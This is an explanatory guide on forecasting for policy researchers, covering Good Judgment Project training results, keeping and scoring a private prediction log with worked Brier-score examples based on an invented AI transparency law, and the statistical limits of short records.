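*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov et al.) analyses forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and finds that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Averaging does little to correct errors that everyone shares. If all three colleagues forgot that Congress might put the Act's text into a larger bill, their average would be wrong in the same direction as their individual estimates. The Good Judgment Project's course therefore taught people to look for different kinds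 of estimates to average, such as those from statistical models, polls and expert panels.

Updating means changing the number by as much as the news deserves. The standard rule works with odds. A probability of 2.5% is the same as odds of 1 to 39, and after a piece of news,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of this news if the President will sign}}{\text{chance of this news if he will not}}$$

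Suppose House leaders schedule a floor vote. A vote is practically certain if the bill is going to become law in time, and the estimates in the table imply about a 13% chance of one if it isn't. The news is therefore nearly eight times as likely if the bill is going to become law in time, which raises the probability of that outcome from 2.5% to 17%. The same figure can be calculated directly from the table, because only the last three steps remain once the bill reaches the floor, and 85% × 25% × 80% is 17%.

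Most news should change a forecast much less. A bill that will become law might be 1.2 times as likely to gain another cosponsor as one that won't, so a new cosponsor would raise the probability from 2.5% to 3%. A lack of news can also change the forecast. Suppose the House still hasn't voted by December 1, and that this would be true of 30% of bills that go on to become law in time but 95% of those that don't. The probability would then fall from 2.5% to about 0.8%.

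People who took the course seem to have learned to change their forecasts more often and in smaller steps. Researchers from the project wrote in Scientific American that trained volunteers did this more than untrained ones, and were more accurate.

If the bill has not been signed by the end of January 3, a forecast of 2.5% gets an almost perfect Brier score, but so would 0.1% or 8%, so the score is little help in reviewing the forecast. The researcher learns more from the intermediate estimates, such as the 15% chance that the bill would reach the floor. If it did reach the floor, the researcher can also check whether the Senate ran out of time or objected to the contents. Each step that was given its own probability can be checked separately, so one slow question yields several pieces of feedback.

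### What the randomized experiment found

The tournament ran for four seasons between September 2011 and May 2015. Each year, volunteers saw 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered important, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. They could answer any of them and update their forecasts as often as they liked. The organizers paid them up to $250 a year for taking part, whatever their accuracy, and showed them how they ranked. Most volunteers had a postgraduate education.

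In year 1, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two courses or to none. One course taught probabilistic reasoning, including comparison classes (the groups of similar cases that base rates come from), historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The other taught scenario thinking, in which people questioned assumptions, looked for the main causes and imagined best and worst cases. It resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received. Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers merged the two in year 2, and in year 3 they added advice on choosing questions and a short module on political reasoning, with quizzes to check understanding.

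Chang and colleagues compared the trained and untrained volunteers who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. They used the doubled version of the Brier score, on which always answering 50% to yes/no questions earns 0.50.

| Year | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario course | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
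| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the 12% in year 2. The paper's text also swaps the two groups' year 4 results, which makes training seem to have made people worse, but the summary table lists them correctly.

The trained and untrained groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in year 2 and 0.3 in year 4. Measured the same way, the year 4 difference is close to the effect of Friedman's two-minute briefing on overconfidence. The tournament result is more impressive, though, because it comes from real forecasts over about nine months.

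It is less clear that the particular lessons were responsible. The scenario course taught different material and did just as well in Chang and colleagues' analysis. Mellers and colleagues, who also included people working in teams, found that the probability course did somewhat better in year 1, but the scenario course still beat no training. Perhaps any serious introduction to the task helps, or the useful part was the warning about biases, which both courses included. Extra effort is a less likely explanation, because in year 4 trained volunteers reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, while untrained volunteers reported 4.1 hours, and the difference was not significant.

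Experience alone did not help. In year 2, untrained volunteers who had already taken part for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In year 3, the returning group scored 0.36, worse than the newcomers' 0.33. This suggests that a few years of policy work alone may not make people better forecasters, especially since these volunteers could see their scores and most policy researchers can't.

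Effort on individual questions did seem to matter, since people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. Trained people made more forecasts per question than untrained people (4.27 against 1.90 in year 3). Chang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains a small part of the benefit of training in years 1 and 3, but they found no clear sign of this effect in years 2 and 4.

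### Which lessons went with accuracy

In year 4, trained volunteers could tick boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts with the box for comparison classes ticked were especially accurate. Their average score was 0.17 (lower is better), against 0.42 for all forecasts with at least one box ticked and 0.49 for those of untrained volunteers. Yet people cited comparison classes in only 580 of 4,627 explanations. They were five times as likely to tick the box for looking for information, which had no significant link with accuracy.

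The political lessons did not measurably improve accuracy. Forecasts that drew on the main players and their preferences, institutional norms or possible surprises were about as accurate as others, and those that drew on "other perspectives" were less accurate. Forecasts that cited post-mortems were also less accurate, but Chang and colleagues point out that people usually conduct a post-mortem after a forecast has gone wrong.

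These are correlations, and the volunteers chose which boxes to tick. Base rates are easiest to find for questions about familiar, recurring events, which may also be easier to forecast. Chang and colleagues treated every explanation as independent, although many came from the same people, so the differences look more certain than they are. The political module gave only short, general advice, so its poor result doesn't mean that knowledge of Congress is useless. In the FRONTIER Act example, the researcher needed such knowledge for nearly every row after the first.

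There is better evidence that the course changed how people reasoned. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the reasons that tournament volunteers wrote for their forecasts. It compared 214 newcomers who had received probability training in years 2 to 4 with 199 who had not. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, as the course had taught them to, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations.

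With about 200 people in each group, that result is hard to reconcile with a benefit of 0.6 standard deviations but is compatible with one of 0.2. Chang and colleagues' results for newcomers are also weaker than their overall results. Training improved newcomers' scores by 10% in year 2, 3% in year 3 and 7% in year 4, and none of these differences was statistically significant. All three favor training, though, so together they are stronger evidence than any one alone. The two analyses used different measures of accuracy and different samples. Karvetski and colleagues could include only people who had written explanations, and untrained forecasters who do so may already be unusually careful.

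Trained newcomers wrote explanations averaging 42.5 words, compared with 29.0 for the others. Karvetski and colleagues also found that human raters gave much higher marks to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A trainee who has learned to mention base rates and write fuller reasons will therefore look better to a mentor even if their forecasts have not improved.

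If training does help, it may work by making people more consistent. *Bias, Information, Noise*, an analysis of the same tournaments, separates gains in accuracy into less systematic error (bias), better use of information and less random scatter (noise). In an interview that the blog Commoncog quotes, Ville Satopää, who helped develop the method, said that the team had used the training to reduce bias, but that it seemed to have reduced noise instead. A fixed routine could plausibly do that, because two researchers who start from Saxena's eleven bills will probably make more similar forecasts than two who start from their impressions of the sponsors.

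### The dispute over choice and timing

Tournament volunteers scored better when they forecast later. In year 1, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last, according to Mellers and colleagues (lower is better). In year 2, the averages were 0.46 and 0.26. These gaps are several times as large as those between trained and untrained people forecasting at the same stage, which were mostly between 0.02 and 0.04.

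The scoring could reward people for waiting, because Chang and colleagues averaged each person's score only over the days on which that person had a forecast in place. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and ends in "yes". Ana says 60% on the first day and changes it to 95% for the last ten days, so her average on the ordinary Brier scale is 0.144. Ben has the same information and opinions but doesn't enter a forecast until day 91, when he says 95%, and he scores 0.0025. Lower scores are better, so Ben appears to be the much better forecaster, even though only Ana provided a forecast during the first 90 days.

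Letting people choose their questions creates a similar problem. The researchers adjusted for difficulty by comparing each person's score with the average on the same question. That stops people from looking good merely by picking easy questions, but it can't fully adjust for someone who answers only questions on subjects they know well.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) reanalysed the first two years using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The models separated forecasting ability from people's choices about which questions to answer and when. In the best-fitting models, accounting for such factors shrank or removed the benefits of training and teamwork, and in some cases reversed them. The reanalysis does not cover years 3 and 4.

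Mellers and colleagues had already checked for some of this in 2014 by including the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question in their analysis, and the effect of training remained significant in both years. The two results conflict partly because the models define ability differently. Nobody can observe ability directly, so which result a reader accepts depends on which assumptions about choice and timing they find more believable.

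Random assignment narrows the disagreement. Before the course, trained and untrained volunteers should have had much the same habits of choosing and waiting. If those habits explain the difference in scores, the likeliest reason is that training changed them. The course would then have caused the better scores, though not by making people better at judging a given question on a given day. (Differences in who dropped out could also have unbalanced the groups.)

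Barbara Mellers accepts that the choice of questions and the timing of forecasts affect scores, but in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* she calls them "not bugs but features or skills that accurate forecasters must have". Someone who knows which questions they can answer, and when they have learned enough to answer them, has a real ability. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) gives some support. It found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, so a person's choices provide information about skill that their forecasts alone do not. But the finding concerns how many questions people answer rather than how well they choose them, and it doesn't show that a course can teach either. The project added its lesson on selecting questions only in year 3, after the two years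 in dispute.

Mellers has proposed to settle the matter through an adversarial collaboration, a study that opposing researchers design together. Everyone would forecast the same questions within the same period, and the researchers would vary only training and teamwork. If trained people still did better, the choice of questions and the timing of forecasts couldn't be the reason. The Mack Institute, the research centre at the Wharton business school that is funding the work, lists the *Adversarial Collaboration* as a research proposal, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

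### When the job sets the questions

Policy researchers can rarely choose which questions to forecast and when, as tournament volunteers can. If a ministry wants advice on a bill by Friday, the researcher can't switch to a bill they know better or wait until the outcome is almost certain. Hauenstein and colleagues' account implies that such researchers should expect little from the course, because they lose the part of the gain that came from choice and timing, and the rest may be close to nothing.

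Mellers's argument is more encouraging, but it doesn't imply that this researcher would get the full 6 to 12% benefit either. If choosing questions and waiting to forecast are skills, the job gives little opportunity to use them. They still have some value where the researcher has discretion, for example in deciding which claims in a memo to put a number on, or in telling a director that a forecast will be much better after next month's committee vote. The rest of the benefit would have to come from base rates, averaging and careful updating, which also work on assigned questions.

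The closest thing to evidence about a Friday deadline is forecasters' scores in a question's first week. Among volunteers working alone, the probability course improved these scores by about 9% in each year, from 0.44 to 0.40 in year 1 and from 0.46 to 0.42 in year 2, with timing held roughly equal. However, the year 2 training effect was statistically significant only in the middle of a question's life, and in that year's teams, trained members did slightly worse than untrained members in the first week (0.40 against 0.38). The volunteers also chose which questions to answer.

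Being unable to choose their own forecasting questions may hurt beginners less than it seems. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, gave 270 novices a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 questions and asked them to forecast three. Those with only three on the menu, and therefore no choice, felt they knew less about their subjects than people who had picked from longer menus, but they were no less accurate. In a companion experiment with 307 people, believing that someone else had picked the questions made no difference to accuracy either. The novices answered only three questions each, in one sitting, so the study could have missed a small effect and couldn't test timing. But it suggests that beginners are not yet good at judging which questions suit them.

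As in Mellers's design, a mentor can give all trainees the same questions and the same deadline, so that no one gains an advantage by waiting. But this won't show whether the course works, because reliably detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 175 people with training and 175 without, far more than any think tank takes on in a year.

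## Keeping and scoring a private prediction log

Policy researchers express most of their opinions in memos and meetings, where nobody sets an exact question or a date for checking the answer. To keep a private prediction log, a researcher writes some of those opinions down as dated forecasts and scores them later. The arithmetic takes minutes, and most of the work is wording the forecasts so that they can be scored.

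### Turning an opinion into claims

Imagine a state AI transparency law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. By July 1, the ten largest AI developers must each publish a safety framework, which six of them already do voluntarily. They must also report serious incidents to the state attorney general, who can fine them and will publish a yearly summary of the reports. A researcher's memo concludes, "This transparency law will have little effect."

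Nobody could score that sentence, because the researcher didn't define "little". Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend what they call Phil Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which asks whether someone who could see the future would know for certain if the thing had happened. When a claim fails the test, as this one does, the guidelines suggest replacing it with several narrower ones. For example, "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes a set of questions about GDP rankings, the dollar's reserve status and public debt.

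The researcher can do the same by asking which events would be surprising if the law really had little effect. On December 7, 2026, the answers might be:

| Claim | Probability | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the six developers that already publish a framework add a commitment to outside audits by July 1, 2027 | 15% | The six frameworks, saved today and again on July 2 |
| The attorney general announces at least one fine or lawsuit under the law in 2027 | 10% | The office's press releases |
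| The first yearly summary, due on March 1, 2028, lists ten or more incidents | 25% | The summary |
| At least one developer says publicly in 2027 that it delayed or withheld a model because of the law | 5% | The ten companies' websites and two named newspapers |

If two or three of these things happen, the memo was probably wrong. None of them measures whether the law makes anyone safer, which is much harder to observe. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, recommends forecasting several such proxies, because a single proxy can fail to track what the person asking cares about. In one of Gil's examples, traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the question resolved as "no".

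Each claim also needs resolution criteria. For the second one, they could read:

- **Counts:** a fine, a settlement that includes a payment, or a lawsuit that cites the law, announced between January 1 and December 31, 2027.
- **Does not count:** a warning letter, an investigation, or a case brought only under consumer-protection law.
- **Source:** the attorney general's press-release page or, if that has disappeared, a report in a national newspaper.
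- **Void if:** a court suspends the law for more than six months of 2027.

A private log needs precise wording too, because vague terms cause trouble even between people who trust each other. Gil describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made from cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. The two sides had not defined "restaurant" or "regularly" and had to appoint an arbiter, who remained unsure of the ruling after making it.

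Naming a backup source for each prediction is worth the extra line, because the first source may not publish the answer. Metaculus once asked what the average ransomware kit would cost in 2022 and planned to take the answer from a Microsoft report, but that year's report didn't include the figure. Nobody found a substitute, so the question went unscored.

Leaving out consumer-protection cases makes the second claim easy to settle but narrow. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about questions on a single numbered bill, such as the earlier one on H.R. 9925. A researcher who wants to know whether the state will punish developers at all should also add a broader entry.

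The fourth claim has a different weakness because "no" is hard to prove. Metaculus threw out a question about whether any prediction market would cost its users at least $1 million before 2023, because confirming that none had would have taken an impractical amount of research. The researcher can avoid this problem by deciding in advance where to look and for how long, and recording "no" if the search finds nothing. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, a sensible limit for a private log too.

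### Conditional forecasts

The same researcher might think that the law would matter more if the state enforced it. Two conditional forecasts make that belief explicit:

- If the attorney general announces a fine or lawsuit in 2027, at least two developers will publish revised frameworks between January 1 and June 30, 2028: 60%.
- If the attorney general announces neither in 2027, at least two developers will do so in the same period: 40%.

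Only one of these forecasts can be scored. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the rule with a pair of questions about whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it didn't. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores the 44% like any other forecast and annuls the 56%, so it doesn't affect anyone's score.

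A private log should follow the same rule. The researcher marks the forecast "void", leaves it in the log and excludes it from the average. It should not count as a success, even though the researcher was right to doubt that the state would act, because the score for the separate 10% forecast of a fine or lawsuit already reflects that.

If a condition has a 10% chance of being met, the researcher would have to write about ten such forecasts to see one scored. The worked example put the chance of the FRONTIER Act becoming law by January 3 at 2.5%, so for forecasts that depend on it, the researcher would need about forty. Many of the conditional forecasts that matter most in policy work depend on measures that probably won't pass. Conditions with a fair chance of being met, such as a committee holding a hearing by March, are better for practice.

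Even a forecast that will probably be void can reveal a mistake. The two conditional forecasts and the 10% chance of enforcement imply an overall probability that at least two developers will revise their frameworks:

$$0.10 \times 60\% + 0.90 \times 40\% = 42\%$$

If the researcher's memo elsewhere treats such revisions as likely, at least one of the numbers has to change.

The gap between 60% and 40% doesn't estimate the effect of enforcement. A serious accident at one company could lead the attorney general to sue and other companies to rewrite their frameworks. Revisions would then be more common in years with lawsuits even if the lawsuits had no influence. Metaculus says that a good pair of questions may be linked by a common cause. A researcher who wants to make a causal claim should explain in the entry why the condition would produce the outcome, since the score can't show that.

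### What goes into an entry

A complete entry for the enforcement claim might look like this (all details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | December 7, 2026; due January 4, 2028 |
| Claim | The attorney general announces a fine or lawsuit under the law in 2027 (criteria as above) |
| Probability | 10% |
| Reasons | The office brought no case in the first year of its last three technology laws, and nobody there works on AI full-time |
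| What would change it | Money for enforcement in the spring budget: up to 20%. A court challenge: down to 5% |
| Source that settles it | The attorney general's press-release page |
| Updates | June 15, 2027: 5%, because an industry group has sued |
| Outcome | No |
| Lesson | The lawsuit mattered less than the office's slow hiring, which I had left out |

The recorded reasons for a forecast matter most when the researcher reviews it, because a score alone isn't enough to judge whether the reasoning was sound. Writing down in advance what evidence would change the probability makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence later.

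The researcher enters each update on a new, dated line and can then score the first and last probabilities separately. The first better reflects the quality of the advice, because it was current when the memo went out. The last benefits from information that came out later, which also gave late forecasters a large advantage in the tournaments.

A workable schedule is to write two or three entries before sending each substantial memo, then spend half an hour a month settling predictions that have come due and checking whether anything listed under "what would change it" has happened. The reasons behind the worst misses are worth rereading every three months. A calibration curve can wait until the end of the year, because there will be too few entries for one before then.

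A private prediction log is hard to keep up. When the first well-known logging site opened, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *Track your calibration* that the two main difficulties were finding good short-term predictions and carrying on when the results were discouraging, "as they probably will be". Tying entries to memos helps with the first, because a memo already contains predictions that someone intends to act on.

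### Spreadsheet or app

PredictionBook, the site Yudkowsky was writing about, shows the risk of relying on someone else's tool. Its owner, Bellroy, made the code read-only in January 2024, according to the archived page for *PredictionBook*. Metaculus no longer lets users create private questions, although its guidelines for question writers still mention them.

Fatebook, made by Sage, is the closest replacement. *Fatebook*, the 2023 launch post, describes a page where the user types a prediction and presses enter. The site later emails the user to ask whether the answer was yes, no or ambiguous, then calculates a Brier score and draws a calibration chart. Entries are private unless the user shares them. The site still seems to be running, since a user has built a phone app that depends on it (*New unofficial Fatebook Android app*). But its developer says in the comments on *Introducing Fatebook*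 that other projects now take up most of his time, so it is worth entering a test prediction first to see whether the reminder arrives.

Calibrate is an open-source Android app. According to its launch post, *Sharpening Your Map*, it has tags, backups and graphs of accuracy over time. Users have to download the installation file from GitHub because the app isn't in Google's store. They can also edit old predictions, which is useful for fixing typos but risky in a record meant to show what they used to think.

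A spreadsheet sends no reminders, and the user has to set up the scoring formula, but it has room for every field in the table above, works offline, and will still open in ten years. Many online spreadsheets also keep a history of changes. Users who start with a spreadsheet can move to Fatebook later, because its developer, Adam B, has added a way to import forecasts from one. For most policy researchers, a spreadsheet with a monthly calendar reminder is the safer choice. Fatebook suits people who know they won't keep a log unless each entry takes a few seconds.

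### Candor and accountability

Congdon (2022), in *On Personal Predictions*, chooses not to publish a personal log because it would look odd to other people and a public version would be a chore to keep up to date. Policy researchers have stronger reasons to keep their logs private. A researcher might put a 70% chance on a partner company breaking its safety commitments, or a 10% chance on their own institute's main proposal becoming law. Few people would publish those numbers, and anyone who had to would be tempted to adjust them, but in a private log they have no reason to write anything except what they believe.

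The drawback of a private log is that nobody else can check it. Its owner can delete an embarrassing entry or give up after a bad month without anyone knowing. The log is therefore weak evidence for an employer or a funder, who would have to take the owner's word for it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that Open Philanthropy's staff made forecasts under their own names where many colleagues could see them, and suggests that this might encourage accuracy even though forecasting was a minor part of the job.

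Letting one other person see the log restores much of the accountability lost by keeping it private. The researcher can send a trusted colleague a copy every month, which the colleague only needs to open if there is a dispute about what the log contained. The colleague can also judge unclear outcomes, preferably without seeing the probabilities. In 2023, Fatebook's developer said that three people had access to the site's database, although they had promised not to read users' questions. Forecasts based on confidential information, such as an unpublished draft bill, therefore shouldn't be stored there. A log on an official's work computer may also count as a government record.

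### Scoring ten entries

The invented log below covers 2027 and belongs to the researcher who wrote the memo on the state transparency law. Each entry's penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the Brier score is the average penalty.

| | Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attorney general publishes reporting rules by March 31 | 80% | No | (0.80 − 0)² = 0.6400 |
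| 2 | The attorney general announces a fine or lawsuit in 2027 | 10% | No | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0100 |
| 3 | At least nine of the ten developers publish a framework by July 1 | 85% | Yes | (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 |
| 4 | An industry group challenges the law in court by June 30 | 40% | Yes | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.3600 |
| 5 | A court suspends the law during 2027 | 15% | No | (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 |
| 6 | The legislature leaves the law in force through June 30 | 97% | Yes | (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009 |
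| 7 | A developer says it delayed or withheld a model because of the law | 5% | No | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| 8 | The attorney general's office hires five technical staff by September 30 | 60% | No | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.3600 |
| 9 | The researcher's own report on the law comes out by May 31 | 90% | No | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.8100 |
| 10 | If there is a fine or lawsuit in 2027, at least two developers revise their frameworks in early 2028 | 60% | Void | None |

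The nine penalties add up to 2.2284, so the Brier score is 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Four entries (1, 3, 8 and 9) predicted that somebody would finish a job on time, and the three that failed account for 81% of the total penalty. The researcher was good at judging what courts and companies would do but expected offices, including their own, to work faster than they did. Next year the researcher could, for example, look up how late the last few sets of rules were before forecasting the next one.

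Entry 9 differs from the others because the researcher could influence the outcome. At the start of the year, Congdon estimated about a 30% chance of meeting a running goal, then joined some running groups and met it. Congdon was pleased, even though the forecast counted as a miss. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they mix judgment with effort and should be scored separately. Without entry 9, this log's score improves to 0.177.

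### How the score can mislead

Easy questions improve the score without showing skill. Hardly anyone expected the legislature to repeal the law within six months, so entry 6 required no skill. Without it, the score would be 0.278, which is worse than guessing. One remedy is to add a column for the probability that a colleague who knew nothing about the subject would give. If that probability is close to the researcher's, the entry provides little evidence about the researcher's skill.

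Overwriting an old forecast without recording the change does more damage. By mid-March, it would have been obvious that the reporting rules would be late. If the researcher had then replaced the 80% in entry 1 with 20%, the year's score would have been 0.181 instead of 0.248. The researcher would have been right to change the forecast, but overwriting the old number would have erased the year's most useful mistake. People often do this without meaning to cheat, because hindsight bias makes the newer number feel like what they had thought all along.

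People who judge their own forecasts also tend to be lenient. Suppose one of the nine frameworks in entry 3 was a two-page statement of principles. If the researcher accepts it as a framework, the score is 0.248, but if not, the 85% forecast was wrong and the score is 0.325. The best protection is a definition written in advance, for example that a framework must name at least one risk and one test for it. If the definition doesn't cover a case, the colleague can decide.

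A researcher can also be too lenient by declaring too many entries void. Metaculus separates questions that fail because nobody can establish what happened from those that fail because the wording didn't cover what happened. The same distinction is useful in a private log. Too many entries that fail because of their wording mean that the researcher needs to write better criteria. If the void entries are mostly predictions that were going badly, the problem is how the researcher is judging them.

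### How little a short record proves

Suppose that after two years the researcher has made 20 forecasts at 80%, and 14 of the events have happened. That is 70%, which looks like overconfidence, but the long-run rate for such events may differ from 70%. If every long-run rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, a Beta distribution shows how plausible each rate is after 14 hits and 6 misses. Its two parameters are the hits plus one and the misses plus one, which gives Beta(15, 7).

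The middle 90% of this curve, called the 90% credible interval, runs from 51% to 83%. (In Excel, BETA.INV(0.05,15,7) and BETA.INV(0.95,15,7) give the two ends.) The interval includes 80%, so the researcher may be perfectly calibrated, but they may also be so overconfident that their "80%" predictions come true only slightly more than half the time. Overconfidence is more likely, since the curve gives only about an 11% chance that the true rate is 80% or more. With 70 hits out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 62% and 77%, which would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

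Comparing two people takes even more data. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.02 per question on average, which is about the gap between trained and untrained volunteers in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, once their doubled scores are halved. On single questions the gap varies a lot, and a standard deviation of 0.15 is a reasonable assumption. After $n$ shared questions, the standard error of the average gap is $0.15/\sqrt{n}$. For a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck,

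$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 = 225$$

Even then, the better forecaster would pass the threshold only about half the time, because the measured gap will be smaller than 0.02 as often as it is larger. The forecaster would need about 450 questions to pass it four times out of five.

Simulations lead to similar conclusions. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compares a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, with others whose forecasts contain random errors. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the gap was statistically significant less than half the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, suggests that distinguishing consistently accurate forecasters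 from lucky ones takes around 100 questions. That many questions may be enough to identify exceptional forecasters, but not to rank ordinary colleagues.

All of these figures assume that the questions are independent, and in a policy log they rarely are. Entries 1 and 8 in the invented log both depended on how quickly the attorney general's office got organized, so a single hiring freeze could have sunk both. If forecasts come in groups of $m$ and the results within each group have a correlation of $r$, the effective number is

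$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If the 225 questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much information as 75 independent questions, and the two forecasters would need 675. The 20 forecasts at 80%, in five groups of four with the same correlation, would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the credible interval would run from roughly 40% to almost 90%. A forecaster therefore learns more from ten forecasts about different laws than from ten about the same law.

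At two entries a week, it would take more than two years to reach 225 entries. Even then, a private log contains no shared questions, so it can't show that its owner is a better forecaster than a colleague. Large errors are easier to spot. If only 8 of the 20 forecasts at 80% had come true, the researcher could tell without a formula that something was wrong.

### Forecasts that come due too late

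The most important policy questions often concern the distant future, and forecasts about it are the hardest to learn from. In 2019, Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. Muehlhauser looked for studies that had graded large collections of old predictions, and commissioned a new one, but found it hard to learn much from any of them.

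Many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. But forecasters in 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

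Precise wording did not always make a forecast easy to score. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration, and usually without a simple baseline for comparison, such as an extension of the existing trend. Perhaps the forecasters didn't expect anyone to check. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies had gone back to grade the forecasts.

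A log solves some of these problems because it records probabilities, sources and due dates, but long-range forecasts still take years to score. Tetlock's first large study of expert predictions, published in 2005, included forecasts of events up to 25 years away, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by then. Further results on the long-range forecasts appeared only in 2023. Most questions in the later Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months, which is a better range for learning. A researcher who believes that the transparency law won't prevent a catastrophe by 2036 should record that belief, but also ask what it implies for the next six months.

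Near-term questions tend to leave out what matters. Muehlhauser reports that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were worded imprecisely, because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible or too laborious to define exactly. Many were too imprecise to judge. A log can include a few forecasts like that, marked as unscorable, because they still record what the researcher expected, which will be hard to remember accurately in five years.

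### Whether keeping a log improves accuracy

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to keep a prediction log and compared their accuracy with that of people who didn't. The closest evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that analysed 47,548 predictions made by 1,846 PredictionBook users over 13 years. Its report, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found weak signs that people did better as they made more predictions, but too many other factors were involved to draw a confident conclusion. For example, inaccurate forecasters may have become discouraged and left. Users also judged their own predictions, with no rankings or prizes to encourage accuracy.

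A clearer finding was that users overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", apparently more so for outcomes further away. Friedman's officials had a similar bias, as does the researcher in the invented log, who wrongly expected three jobs to be finished on time. It takes little effort to reread each new entry and ask what would have to go right for the answer to be "yes".

The Good Judgment Project gives some reason to doubt that keeping a log improves accuracy by itself. Taking part was much like keeping one, but after a year, untrained volunteers were no more accurate than newcomers.

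Medical experiments disagree on whether feedback improves calibration. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and then ten more as a test. Some learned whether each of the first 20 diagnoses was right, some also learned why, and a control group learned neither. Confidence explained 5% of the variation in accuracy in the control group, 12% among those told whether they were right, and 19% among those who also got an explanation. However, the interns may simply have become better at reading X-rays. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* found no improvement in calibration when doctors learned the correct diagnosis after each case, and those doctors became more underconfident about the cases they had got right.

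In both experiments, feedback came while the case was still fresh, but a policy log gives it months later. *Takeaways from calibration training*, which draws on about 500 practice questions and about 100 predictions about everyday life, calls immediate feedback crucial and describes feeling less well calibrated whenever the type of question changed. That is discouraging for someone who hopes a log will gradually improve their sense of probability.

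The same person did learn something specific from the everyday predictions. Only three of the ten events given a two-thirds chance had happened. When they reread those predictions, they noticed a habit of saying "two-thirds" whenever a situation was too confusing to analyse and they had to rely on gut feeling. They planned to think twice before using that number again.

A perfectly calibrated person would get three or fewer right out of ten forecasts at two-thirds confidence only 2% of the time, but someone who checks seven confidence levels has up to a 13% chance of finding at least one result this bad by luck alone. The habit may well have been real, because there was a plausible explanation for it as well as a low number. The next ten forecasts at two-thirds would be a better test than the ten that suggested it.

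## Comparing a record with crowds, experts and AI systems

A researcher can use a private log to work out how large their errors were, but not whether anyone else would have made smaller ones. To find that out, they need forecasts of the same events made at the same time by colleagues, forecasting sites, recognized experts or AI systems. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many kinds of question.

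### How 0.15 can be worse than 0.22

Suppose a researcher gives each of 20 AI bills a 37% chance of becoming law this year, and one does. The researcher's Brier score is 0.15, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A colleague who knew only that about one such bill in 20 becomes law, and gave each bill a 5% chance, would do better still, with a score of 0.0475.

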